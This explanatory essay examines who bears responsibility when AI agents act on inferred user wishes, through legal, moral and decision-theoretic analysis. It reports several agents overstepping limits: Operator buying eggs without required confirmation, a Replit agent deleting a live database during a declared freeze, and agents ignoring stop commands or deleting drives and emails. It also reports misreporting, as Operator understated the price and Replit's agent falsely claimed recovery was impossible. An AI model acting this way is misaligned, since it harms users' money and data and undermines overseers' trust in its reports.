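# Who is responsible when an AI acts on what it infers a user wants

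## What it means to act on an inferred wish

Many AI systems act on wishes their users never put into words. A phone keyboard finishes a sentence, an assistive robot arm steers toward the cup its user seems to be reaching for, and a shopping agent buys what a vague request appears to call for. Stated intent is what the user expressly tells the system to do, while inferred intent is what the system concludes the user wants, without being told, based on behaviour, context, past data or brain signals.

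People disagree about who is responsible when an AI acts on what it infers a user wants. Some hold the user responsible, and others the provider, the company that builds or runs the system. A middle position divides responsibility between the two according to what the user delegated. Some writers doubt that anyone is fully responsible.

### The egg purchase

In February 2025, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried out Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An AI agent takes actions to carry out tasks, such as clicking, sending, editing or buying, as well as producing text. Operator used its own web browser. Fowler writes in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) that he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address.

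To run the search, Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services. Those accounts had saved credit cards, so Operator could also make purchases, which Fowler says he did not think about at the time. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, where orders had a $20 minimum. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and a 25-cent bag fee brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the order only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 7 February 2025 on its *Operator* page.

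Operator's confirmation safeguard failed. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document from two weeks earlier, describes a model that should ask the user before finalizing any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's written instructions to Operator, which were to get final confirmation before submitting a purchase but not to ask before adding items to a cart. When Fowler reported the incident, OpenAI replied that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

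OpenAI's own tests had shown that, across 607 tasks, Operator's model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. Without safeguards, the model had made 13 errors on 100 typical prompts. Eight took only minutes to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It later moved Operator to a newer model with extra training on when to ask for confirmation.

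Why Operator placed the order remains unclear. It may have inferred that Fowler wanted eggs delivered because he asked for the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Or it may have been clicking through to the final price, as Fowler had suggested on the earlier site, and gone one screen too far. It reported the wrong total, which would be consistent with misreading the checkout page. Misreading the page would require a different fix from misreading Fowler's wish, even though the charge to his card would be the same.

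### Four situations

How far an act departs from stated intent depends on what the user has said about it.

| Situation | What the user has said | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a stated instruction | To do this act | An agent deletes the emails under a label the user named |
| Filling a gap in an instruction | To do something of this kind, with details missing | An agent picks the flight when the user asked only for "a flight to London" |
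| Acting on a wish never stated | Nothing about this act | A robot arm moves toward a cup the user has not mentioned |
| Acting against a stated instruction | Not to do this act | A coding agent changes a live system during a freeze |

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the flight example in *Value of Information*. They point out that such a request leaves out the budget, the departure time and any tolerance for layovers, so it doesn't settle which flight to book. Past choices can narrow the options, but the agent still has to guess. In one of their experiments, the agent sees five earlier rounds of a user's flight selections before it has to predict the next.

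A system can fill a gap badly while staying within the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who asked an image tool to make her headshot more professional and got back a picture of herself with lighter skin and blue eyes. The study sorts 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 ways that interactions between people and AI agents fail. The largest group, with 261 incidents, is boundary violation, in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Both the headshot and the eggs fall into this group, so it does not separate a badly filled gap from an act the user never requested. In 170 of the 261 incidents, the user was involved in each step, so overreach is not confined to agents working alone. Wang and colleagues stress that these counts reflect what reached the public record, not how often each failure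 occurs.

The egg purchase belongs with the wishes never stated. Fowler asked for a search, which left Operator a gap it could reasonably fill by choosing the shop, but he had said nothing about buying. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites the case as an "errant tool" problem, in which an agent exceeds the user's wishes. Its fuller discussion supposes an agent sent out to buy groceries and asks what price its implied authority would cover, meaning the authority an agent reasonably takes a task to need. If Fowler had made that request, the purchase would have filled a gap in it, and the dispute would be over whether $31.43 was too much. Because he asked only for a search, buying the eggs at any price would have been wrong.

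The same click also violated an instruction from OpenAI, the provider, which had told Operator not to buy without asking. Fowler had never told it not to buy.

Predictive text mostly fills gaps by completing a word or sentence the user has begun. This is an offer if the keyboard waits for a tap, and an act if it changes the text by itself. A ready-made reply to a message the user has not begun to answer is based on an unstated wish. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands, movement or speech. Someone speaking through a BCI is trying to state something, and the decoder fills gaps in that statement by picking the most likely word where the signal is unclear.

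Shared control combines a person's commands and a machine's into one movement or output, and robots built this way routinely act on unstated wishes. The user pushes a joystick and never names the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) explains why designers accept this. Goals often lie on a continuum, such as where to set an object down or how large a bite of food to cut, and nobody can specify them precisely. Earlier research also suggested that forcing people to spell out their goals makes the collaboration worse.

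A user who steers a machine with a joystick has still not stated the machine's goal. The robot arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) scores low on a scale of how far the operator is out of the loop, but high on a scale of how far the robot itself works toward a goal. A coding or shopping agent can move through several of the four situations in a single task.

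### The Replit case

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing on the live system was to change (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had been testing the agent and had expressly told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

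Uncertainty about Lemkin's wishes doesn't explain this, because he had stated them. A better understanding of what shoppers mean by "find" might have prevented Fowler's unwanted egg purchase, but better inference would not have told the AI anything about Lemkin's wishes that he hadn't already typed.

The remedies differ accordingly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. These measures limit what the agent can reach or how lasting the damage is, but they don't improve its guesses about users. Wang and colleagues classify the case as "insufficient control". They argue that typed prohibitions fail because they arrive through the same channel as every other instruction, so the agent weighs them against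 the rest rather than being blocked by them. In a similar incident they describe, an agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a Meta researcher's email in bulk, and repeated commands to stop had no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted.

The Replit agent's own account of events deserves little weight, because a language model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies stated that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked at empty query results. They also stated that a rollback would not work, which was wrong, and Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

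Disobedience can be hard to distinguish from acting on an inferred wish. An agent may break a rule because it has inferred that the user would want an exception, as an employee might force a locked door to reach a fire. But that inference has to outweigh an explicit "no", and in Lemkin's case the instruction itself gave the agent the option of asking.

### Inference as a probability over wishes

Researchers commonly treat the guessing of wishes as a problem in probability. The system begins with a set of possible wishes and a figure for how likely each one is before the user does anything, known as the prior. It then revises those figures in the light of what the user does, by Bayes' rule:

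P(wish given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given wish) × P(wish)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system works out the right-hand side for every wish in the set and scales the results so they add up to 1.

In an invented example based on the egg request, 60% of the people who bring a grocery request to a shopping agent want to buy and 40% want only a price. Buyers tend to write "order" or "get me", so perhaps 20% of them would phrase the request as Fowler did, compared with 60% of those who want a price. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for buying and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for a price, so given Fowler's wording, the probability is one-third for buying and two-thirds for a price. The wording should therefore change the system's inference from a purchase to a price check.

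Fowler then logged in to his grocery accounts. Operator needed the logins to search, so both buyers and price-checkers would have supplied them, and the odds should not change. A cruder system might assume that 90% of buyers log in and only 30% of price-checkers do. The products would then be 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108 and 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and the probability of buying would rise to 60%. That assumption alone would make buying more likely than price-checking, reversing the earlier odds. No public account shows Operator making such a calculation, but any system that infers wishes relies on assumptions like these, whether or not anyone has written them down.

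Published systems make their prior assumptions about a person's goals explicit. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), the prior for each goal is inversely proportional to the effort needed to reach it, so nearby objects start with a higher probability. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) uses what people say as well as what they do. Its method multiplies the prior for each goal by the probability of the instruction under that goal, and then by the probability of each action that follows. The instruction rules out most goals, and the person's later actions fill the remaining gap by showing which of the other goals are more likely.

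An open-ended request does not come with a fixed list of things the user might want. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose a few possible intents, score how well each fits the conversation, and revise the scores as the user replies.

An AI cannot infer a wish that is missing from its set of possible wishes, because that wish has a prior probability of zero and no evidence can raise it. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm with a fixed list of tasks that does not include opening the fridge. When the user guides the arm toward the fridge door, it cannot identify the task, even if the user repeats the motion every day. The paper's own design learns new tasks from repetition and hands control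 back to the user when the current movements resemble nothing it has recorded. Handing back control matters for responsibility, since an arm that does not do so may confidently help with the wrong task.

An AI can sometimes act well without knowing which wish is the true one. In a feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues found that a robot that waited until it was confident which bite the user wanted helped only 31% of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach that confidence. Their alternative turned the fork the right way and moved it toward all the bites at once, which was useful whichever one the user wanted. Similarly, in Fowler's errand, filling the basket and reporting the full price would have been equally useful to someone buying and someone only checking the price, and OpenAI's instructions told Operator to pause at that point.

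### When to ask and when to act

Beyond such a step, the system has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking. A simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, B the benefit of the right act, H the harm of a wrong one, and c the cost of a question to the user, in time and attention. Assume that a question always leads to the right act. Then:

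- acting at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average
- asking first is worth B − c

Acting beats asking when pB − (1 − p)H > B − c, which rearranges to

c > (1 − p)(B + H).

B appears on the right because a wrong guess costs the user twice: the harm happens, and the benefit does not.

With p = 0.95, B = 5 and H = 30, the threshold is 0.05 × 35 = 1.75. Acting at once is worth 4.75 − 1.50 = 3.25. Asking is worth 4 if the question's burden on the user is 1, and 3 if it is 2. A system that is 95% sure should therefore still ask unless that burden exceeds 1.75, about a third of the task's value. With the same B and H but the egg example's one-third probability of buying, the threshold rises to more than 23.

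This comparison leaves out the option of doing nothing. If doing nothing has a value of zero, acting is better only when p is greater than H/(B + H), which is about 86% here. Below that threshold, the system should not go ahead, even if asking the user would be very burdensome.

(1 − p)(B + H) is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much knowing the answer improves the final act on average. Dong and colleagues built an agent that uses this value. At each turn, a language model estimates the value of several candidate questions and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts. They tested it against several rivals, including agents that ask until their confidence passes a fixed level, and it matched or beat the best-tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. The arithmetic above suggests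 that fixed levels struggle because the confidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the penalty for asking is 0.5 and B is 5, acting is justified at 92% confidence when a mistake does 1 unit of harm, but only at 98.6% when it does 30.

Acting without asking is more often the better choice when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the user can correct a wrong act with effort k and still get the full benefit. Acting is then worth B − (1 − p)k, and it is better than asking when c > (1 − p)k. With p = 0.95 and k = 2, the threshold falls to 0.1, so acting is better unless the question is very little trouble to the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this possibility into their agent and found that it asked less when users could correct its answers, while the other methods they compared asked more. On a set of household cooking tasks, their agent satisfied 56–59% of users'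 hidden preferences, against 44% for a model trained specially to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored around six points higher than an agent that always asked. Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results show that the rule works as designed but are weaker evidence of how real people would react to the questions.

The same experiments give reason for caution about more capable models. Standard reasoning models, left to their own judgement, asked fewer questions when the researchers had them reason more. The extra reasoning seemed to go into polishing an answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request.

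How easy a correction is depends on how the system was built. A single command restores code under version control. But in another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing the cache of a single project when it deleted a user's whole drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

Someone has to choose each of the quantities in the rule. Dong and colleagues gave a correct guess at an animal a value of 1 and a correct medical diagnosis a value of 10. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalized messages according to their length, with a setting that users could adjust. OpenAI chose more coarsely, sorting Operator's actions by severity and ease of reversal. Operator had to ask for confirmation before making a purchase and could not trade stocks. Fowler set none of these values, even though H represented his money.

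The burden of a question also depends on what else the person and the agent could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a case in which several tasks share one person's attention. An agent that searches for a missing detail itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks. An agent that asks may be able to keep working while it waits for an answer.

Even p is partly a choice, because it comes from the system's own model of its users. In the worked example, a system that estimates it is right 99% of the time will skip any question that costs more than 0.35. If it is actually right 80% of the time, that cutoff should have been 7.

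### Kinds of responsibility

To ask who is responsible for the eggs is to ask several things at once, and the answers can name different people.

Causal responsibility concerns who or what brought about the result. Fowler typed the request, supplied the logins and walked away. Operator placed the order. OpenAI released a model it knew would sometimes skip the confirmation. The eggs would not have been bought if any one of these things had not happened, so causation alone does not single out one responsible party.

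On the usual account, a person deserves moral blame only if they could have foreseen the outcome and had enough control to prevent it. Fowler could have stayed at his desk, but he had asked for a search and had no reason to expect a bill. OpenAI had measured the failure rate and could change the product. Lemkin had forbidden the act outright, so there is little to blame him for except using the tool on live data.

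Legal liability determines who must pay for a loss, which in the case of the eggs is $31.43. The party to blame is often liable, but the law can also make a careful party pay, and it can leave a victim without compensation even though someone behaved badly.

Authorship concerns whose act or words the result is. It hardly matters when an AI orders groceries, but it matters a great deal when a decoder supplies a word in a paralysed patient's apology or refusal of treatment, because those count only if they are the patient's own. A related idea is ownership, which means that a person endorses an output as expressing what they wanted to say or do. People can therefore own a sentence they did little to produce, or disown one they typed themselves.

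The duty to explain and repair concerns what should happen after something goes wrong, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Both systems met this duty poorly, because Operator misreported the price and Replit's agent misreported the chances of recovery. Staff at both companies acknowledged the failures and promised changes, while Lemkin restored his data himself.

Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often three different people. They also assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the deployment, because the configuration determines what a user can see, stop or undo. If someone had set up Operator so that it could only report, the same request would have returned a list of eggs. In one incident they describe, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another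 member from a waitlist and then could not restore the place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user, so a confirmation prompt would have gone to the user rather than to the person who stood to lose the place.

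## The view that the user is responsible

The simplest view is that an AI system is a tool and its user is responsible for what it does, just as a carpenter is responsible for a badly driven nail no matter who made the hammer. On this view, the user of a shopping agent or a robot arm is responsible even when the system acts on a guess about what the user wants.

Several facts about users support this view. They chose the tool and could usually have done the task another way. They started it, and often nobody else can stop it. They also benefit when a guess turns out well, so it seems fair that they bear the loss when one turns out badly. These reasons apply whether or not the user foresaw the particular act.

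Another argument for holding the user responsible is that it protects third parties. When a grocery service receives an order from a logged-in account with a saved card, it cannot tell whether a person placed the order or an agent guessed that the person wanted it. If buyers could cancel any order their software had placed on a wrong guess, no shop could rely on an order until the buyer had confirmed it some other way. Holding the account holder to the purchase gives the shop a known person to deal with.

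American law on electronic contracts has taken this position for decades. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The drafters' commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool and says the person who employs it is generally responsible for the results, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own".

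The shop's need for a known buyer explains why Fowler should pay Instacart for the eggs, but not why he should be unable to recover the money from OpenAI. That further claim depends on the other reasons, about choice and benefit.

### Blame when a device misreads its user

Moral blame is a harder test for the tool view than a grocery bill, and the hardest cases involve brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), because they act on brain signals. Suppose a BCI-controlled arm hits a bystander. It seems natural to ask first whether the device read the user correctly. If it did, the user struck someone. Otherwise, the device malfunctioned and the user is innocent.

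Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that this requirement is confused. Rathkopf holds that, at least when judging moral culpability, we should view action through a BCI as we view action through ordinary tools, even though a BCI is a complex tool.

Ordinary tools show why this view is plausible. When a car hits a pedestrian, people judge the driver by what she meant to do, what she knew about the car and how carefully she drove, not by whether the car interpreted her intentions correctly. A driver who speeds through a crowd knowing her brakes are failing is to blame, but one whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is not. In both cases the car failed to do what the driver wanted, so that failure cannot determine whether she is to blame.

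Decoded speech leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a decoder displays the wrong word, and the user notices that it is crueller than the one she had in mind but sends it anyway. She is responsible for the message despite the decoder's mistake. Now suppose the decoder correctly reads an insult she was only thinking and speaks it aloud before she can stop it. She is not to blame, because she did not choose to insult anyone. Correct decoding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for blame.

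In both speech cases, the user's responsibility depends on whether they had a chance to approve the output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) requires users to recognize decoded content and confirm it as their own expression before it enters ordinary communication and systems of responsibility. This is stricter than the tool view, under which a user can also be to blame for careless use. The stricter rule suits speech better than movement. Wheelchair users don't confirm each turn, but one who steers recklessly through a crowd should still be to blame.

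The tool view must also account for outputs the user never wanted. In *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, Miller describes a BCI that makes a movement immediately when the user has only formed an intention to do something illicit in the future. Someone without an implant could make the same plan and drop it before acting. Miller treats the case as a problem of moral luck, in which a person's responsibility depends partly on factors beyond their control.

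Suppose a man plans to shoot a rival next week, but his rifle goes off while he is cleaning it and kills the rival, who is walking past. The man is to blame for the plan and for any carelessness with the rifle, but he did not carry out the plan. If we treat the BCI as a tool, the same is true of its user. The example also shows why a decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to responsibility, since the device in Miller's case correctly decoded what the user intended and its only error was the timing.

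The comparison is less fair to a BCI user who depends on the device to move. The man can lock the rifle away before he thinks about his rival, but this user cannot easily put the BCI away and may be unable to keep a plan from producing a signal. Miller warns in *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that people in this position may deserve more blame and punishment than others merely because of factors outside their control. The tool view can avoid that result by counting only carelessness the user could have prevented. But then a careful user bears no blame for an unwanted output, and someone else may have to compensate the victim.

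### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a US appeals court treated an AI agent as its user's tool in a dispute over anti-hacking law. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize the company's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

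Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and under a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

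The judge who issued the injunction against Perplexity could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily given that party their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Perplexity appealed, and stays kept the injunction from taking effect in the meantime (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

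Stockopedia reports that, at the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a comparison in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It reasoned first that the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Either the user or Perplexity therefore had to be the one who accessed the computer.

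The court chose between them based on how the product worked. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser handles the communication with Amazon. The court concluded from this that the Assistant could not work wholly independently, writing that it "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

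The court held that the user had "accessed" Amazon with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. It distinguished *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly.

The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. Under the rule of lenity, courts read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Amazon's evidence of harm to itself did not persuade the judges. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might guess badly and fail to pick the best price or product for a customer, but the court found this argument comparatively weak and abstract.

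The decision settles little outside anti-hacking law. The judges were assessing Amazon's chances on an early record, and they wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). ZwillGen points out that they also did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. The judges sent the case back to the district court.

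The ruling protects Perplexity by naming its customers as the ones who entered Amazon's computers. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments below McCarthy's account of the ruling, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the ruling means for those users and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them.

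### Acts the user never requested

Two facts supported the finding that the user accessed Amazon: the user had directed the Assistant, and the traffic ran through the user's computer. When an agent acts on an inferred wish, the traffic may still run through the user's computer even though the user did not direct the action, so only the second fact would support such a finding.

Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to compare egg prices on Amazon, and it places an order. The user directed the visit, so by the court's reasoning the user still accessed Amazon. But the court took access to mean "entering a computer system itself". The ruling does not address whether the user bought the eggs, which is a question of contract.

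Suppose the user asks for prices at one shop, and the Assistant opens a different shop's site with a saved login. The traffic still runs through the user's computer, but the user did not direct this visit, and the CFAA covers only intentional access. The Assistant is not a person, so it cannot be the one who accessed the site. Perplexity's servers did not contact the shop directly. Taken literally, the August reasoning could mean that nobody intentionally accessed the second shop's site.

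A court could avoid that result by giving more weight to the instructions from Perplexity's servers, since those instructions sent the browser to the second shop. Cooley reads the Ninth Circuit's opinion as allowing a different outcome where a company exercises greater control over its agent or where its servers communicate directly with the website. Operator might have met the second condition, because it ran in its own browser rather than the one on Fowler's computer.

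The ruling is therefore good authority for holding users responsible for visits they asked for, but much weaker authority for holding them responsible for acts the system inferred they wanted. As a user gives less direction, the provider's system chooses more of what to do, and the court's first supporting fact applies less.

### Errors under electronic contracting rules

The law of electronic contracts goes further, because it can bind users to acts they did not review. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the agents' actions. The drafters answered the objection that nobody intended the deal by saying that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

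In the drafters' own example, a business programs a computer to order goods when its stock data meets certain conditions, so the business has stated in advance what to buy and when. A person who asks an agent to find eggs has neither given such instructions nor programmed the agent, so the intention has to come from use alone. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz's objection that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. The drafters foresaw part of this problem in 1999, when they wrote that AI might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

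Section 10 deals with mistakes, and its best-known protection is for human error. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a shop's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must promptly notify the shop, must return or destroy the goods as instructed, and must not have benefited from them. Parties cannot contract out of this rule. The drafters intended it to encourage shops to add confirmation screens.

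This protection does not fit a wrong guess by the buyer's own agent, because the individual has to make the slip, and has to make it while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". A user might argue that Operator is OpenAI's electronic agent and that a badly worded request to it was such a slip. But section 10 concerns transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and OpenAI was not a party to the sale of eggs.

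The general law of mistake governs errors by the software itself, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught them. In one situation the drafters describe, that law releases a mistaken party who does not bear the risk of the mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. A shop that receives an ordinary order for a dozen eggs has no reason to know that the order is a mistake.

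The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. It applies to AI systems, including ones that third parties operate. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated action; otherwise, it is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose" (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the accompanying guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps.

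Fowler could argue that he used Operator for the purpose of searching, not buying. Article 7 makes that argument difficult, since it bars a court from refusing to attribute an action solely because its outcome was unexpected. The factors also point to both parties, because Fowler deployed Operator and stood to benefit, while OpenAI set most of the parameters.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, offers limited relief for surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

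- the party bound by the action could not reasonably have expected it
- the other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

Fowler might satisfy the first condition, although OpenAI had published its error rates and the guide treats information about how a system works as relevant. He would probably fail the second, because Instacart could not have known from a $31.43 grocery order that he had not wanted it, as it could have from an order for 1,000 dozen eggs to a private address.

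The second condition also gives users a reason to have their agents identify themselves. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a person has less reason to suspect that an order was based on a guess. Perplexity made it harder for Amazon to block the Assistant by declining to label its traffic, but similar concealment could weaken a user's case for cancelling an unexpected purchase.

Attributing an AI's action to the user does not mean the user must ultimately bear the loss. UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution, which links an output to a person instead of to the system, from liability for the consequences. The Model Law does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. Payment rules may also let a user recover money even when the contract with the shop is valid.

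### Whether users can foresee a guess

Critics of the tool view object that users cannot predict what an AI will infer and often have no chance to review the inference before the AI acts on it. A hammer does much the same thing every time, but an agent given the same request can search for a product one day and buy it another. If blame requires foresight and control, users seem to have too little of either to be blamed.

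Defenders can reply that a user who chooses to delegate accepts some risk of error, even if the user cannot predict which error will occur. At the 92% confirmation rate from OpenAI's tests, a user who sends Operator on ten errands that each call for one confirmation has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of at least one missed confirmation, assuming the errors are independent. A user who knew this figure could expect an unapproved act eventually, without knowing when it would happen or what it would be.

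Negligence law likewise depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its details. In a thought experiment from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an owner controls a grocery robot by brain signals. Through lack of foresight, the owner controls it badly, and it mows down 40 people at a deli counter. The case is awkward for criminal law because the owner neither intended the harm nor physically carried it out. Negligence fits better, because anyone sending a powerful machine into a crowded shop should foresee that it might hit people, whether or not they could foresee the deli counter.

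Foreseeability alone does not make a user careless, because almost any use of a tool carries some foreseeable risk. American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In Fowler's case, the precaution was to stay and watch the screen. If the 8% rate of missed confirmations is the most he should have expected, the average loss from leaving was at most 0.08 × $31.43, or about $2.50. Watching would also have defeated much of the purpose of handing over the errand, so it is hard to call him careless for walking away.

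The same comparison is less favourable to someone who gives an agent access to a company's live database. A mistake there could destroy records that many people depend on, so even a small chance of error would justify working on a copy. Lemkin is more open to criticism on this ground than Fowler, even though he had expressly forbidden the change. But Replit began separating development and live databases automatically only after the deletion, and it could protect every customer with one change that each would otherwise have had to make alone.

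The reply about delegation also depends on the user having had a real choice. Fowler could have searched for eggs himself, and a shopper who dislikes an agent's error rate can stop using it. A paralysed person who speaks through a decoder may have no other way to speak as quickly. That person accepts the device's errors in a much weaker sense, and it would be unfair to treat their decision to speak at all as accepting responsibility for every word the decoder picks.

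## The view that the company behind the system is responsible

Those who hold the provider responsible argue that a wrong guess the user could neither foresee nor prevent is the provider's own act. Their reason is that the provider supplies the system that turns the user's request into a purchase, a movement or a deleted file.

The provider picks the data from which the system learns what people usually mean. It also sets the default assumptions that fill gaps in a request and decides how sure the system must be before it acts without asking. A user who types an instruction has chosen the act, but when the system acts on a wish the user never stated, the choice comes from the provider's model of what similar users tend to want.

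The provider is also the only party that sees errors across all users. Fowler saw one unwanted order, while OpenAI had measured how often its model skipped a confirmation. If an agent handles a million errands a week that each call for one confirmation, and it skips 8% of those confirmations, it will act without approval 80,000 times. The provider can predict that total, even though each case looks like an accident to the user concerned.

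The weak point in this argument is that nobody at OpenAI decided to buy Fowler's eggs. The company chose how its system guesses what users want, and critics of the argument can say that this falls short of choosing the purchase. The argument therefore depends largely on how deliberately providers shape those guesses.

### The rules developers give their models

The leading developers publish detailed instructions on how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training its Claude models. It tells Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its substance changed.

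The constitution also covers wishes that users don't state. A person who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Claude should also respect preferences that the user might never mention because they seem obvious, such as staying in the same programming language. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

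OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is stricter about action. A model may consider a user's implicit goals when interpreting an instruction, but it must not pursue goals on its own that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague itself. For longer tasks, the user and the model must share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. The model may not go beyond this scope, even if that seems best for the user.

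The Model Spec gives the example of a request to book a business trip to London. The model lists what it plans to do, proposes a budget of $4,000 and states that it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can then correct the guess before the model spends any money. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the rule on scope to September 2025, seven months after the egg purchase. They describe the updates since October 2025 as mainly about other subjects, such as how models should treat teenagers.

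The Model Spec also tells models to assume that users have goals "similar to an average, reasonable human being", which spares people trivial questions. OpenAI chose this default, and it will cause models to guess wrong more often about what users with unusual wishes want.

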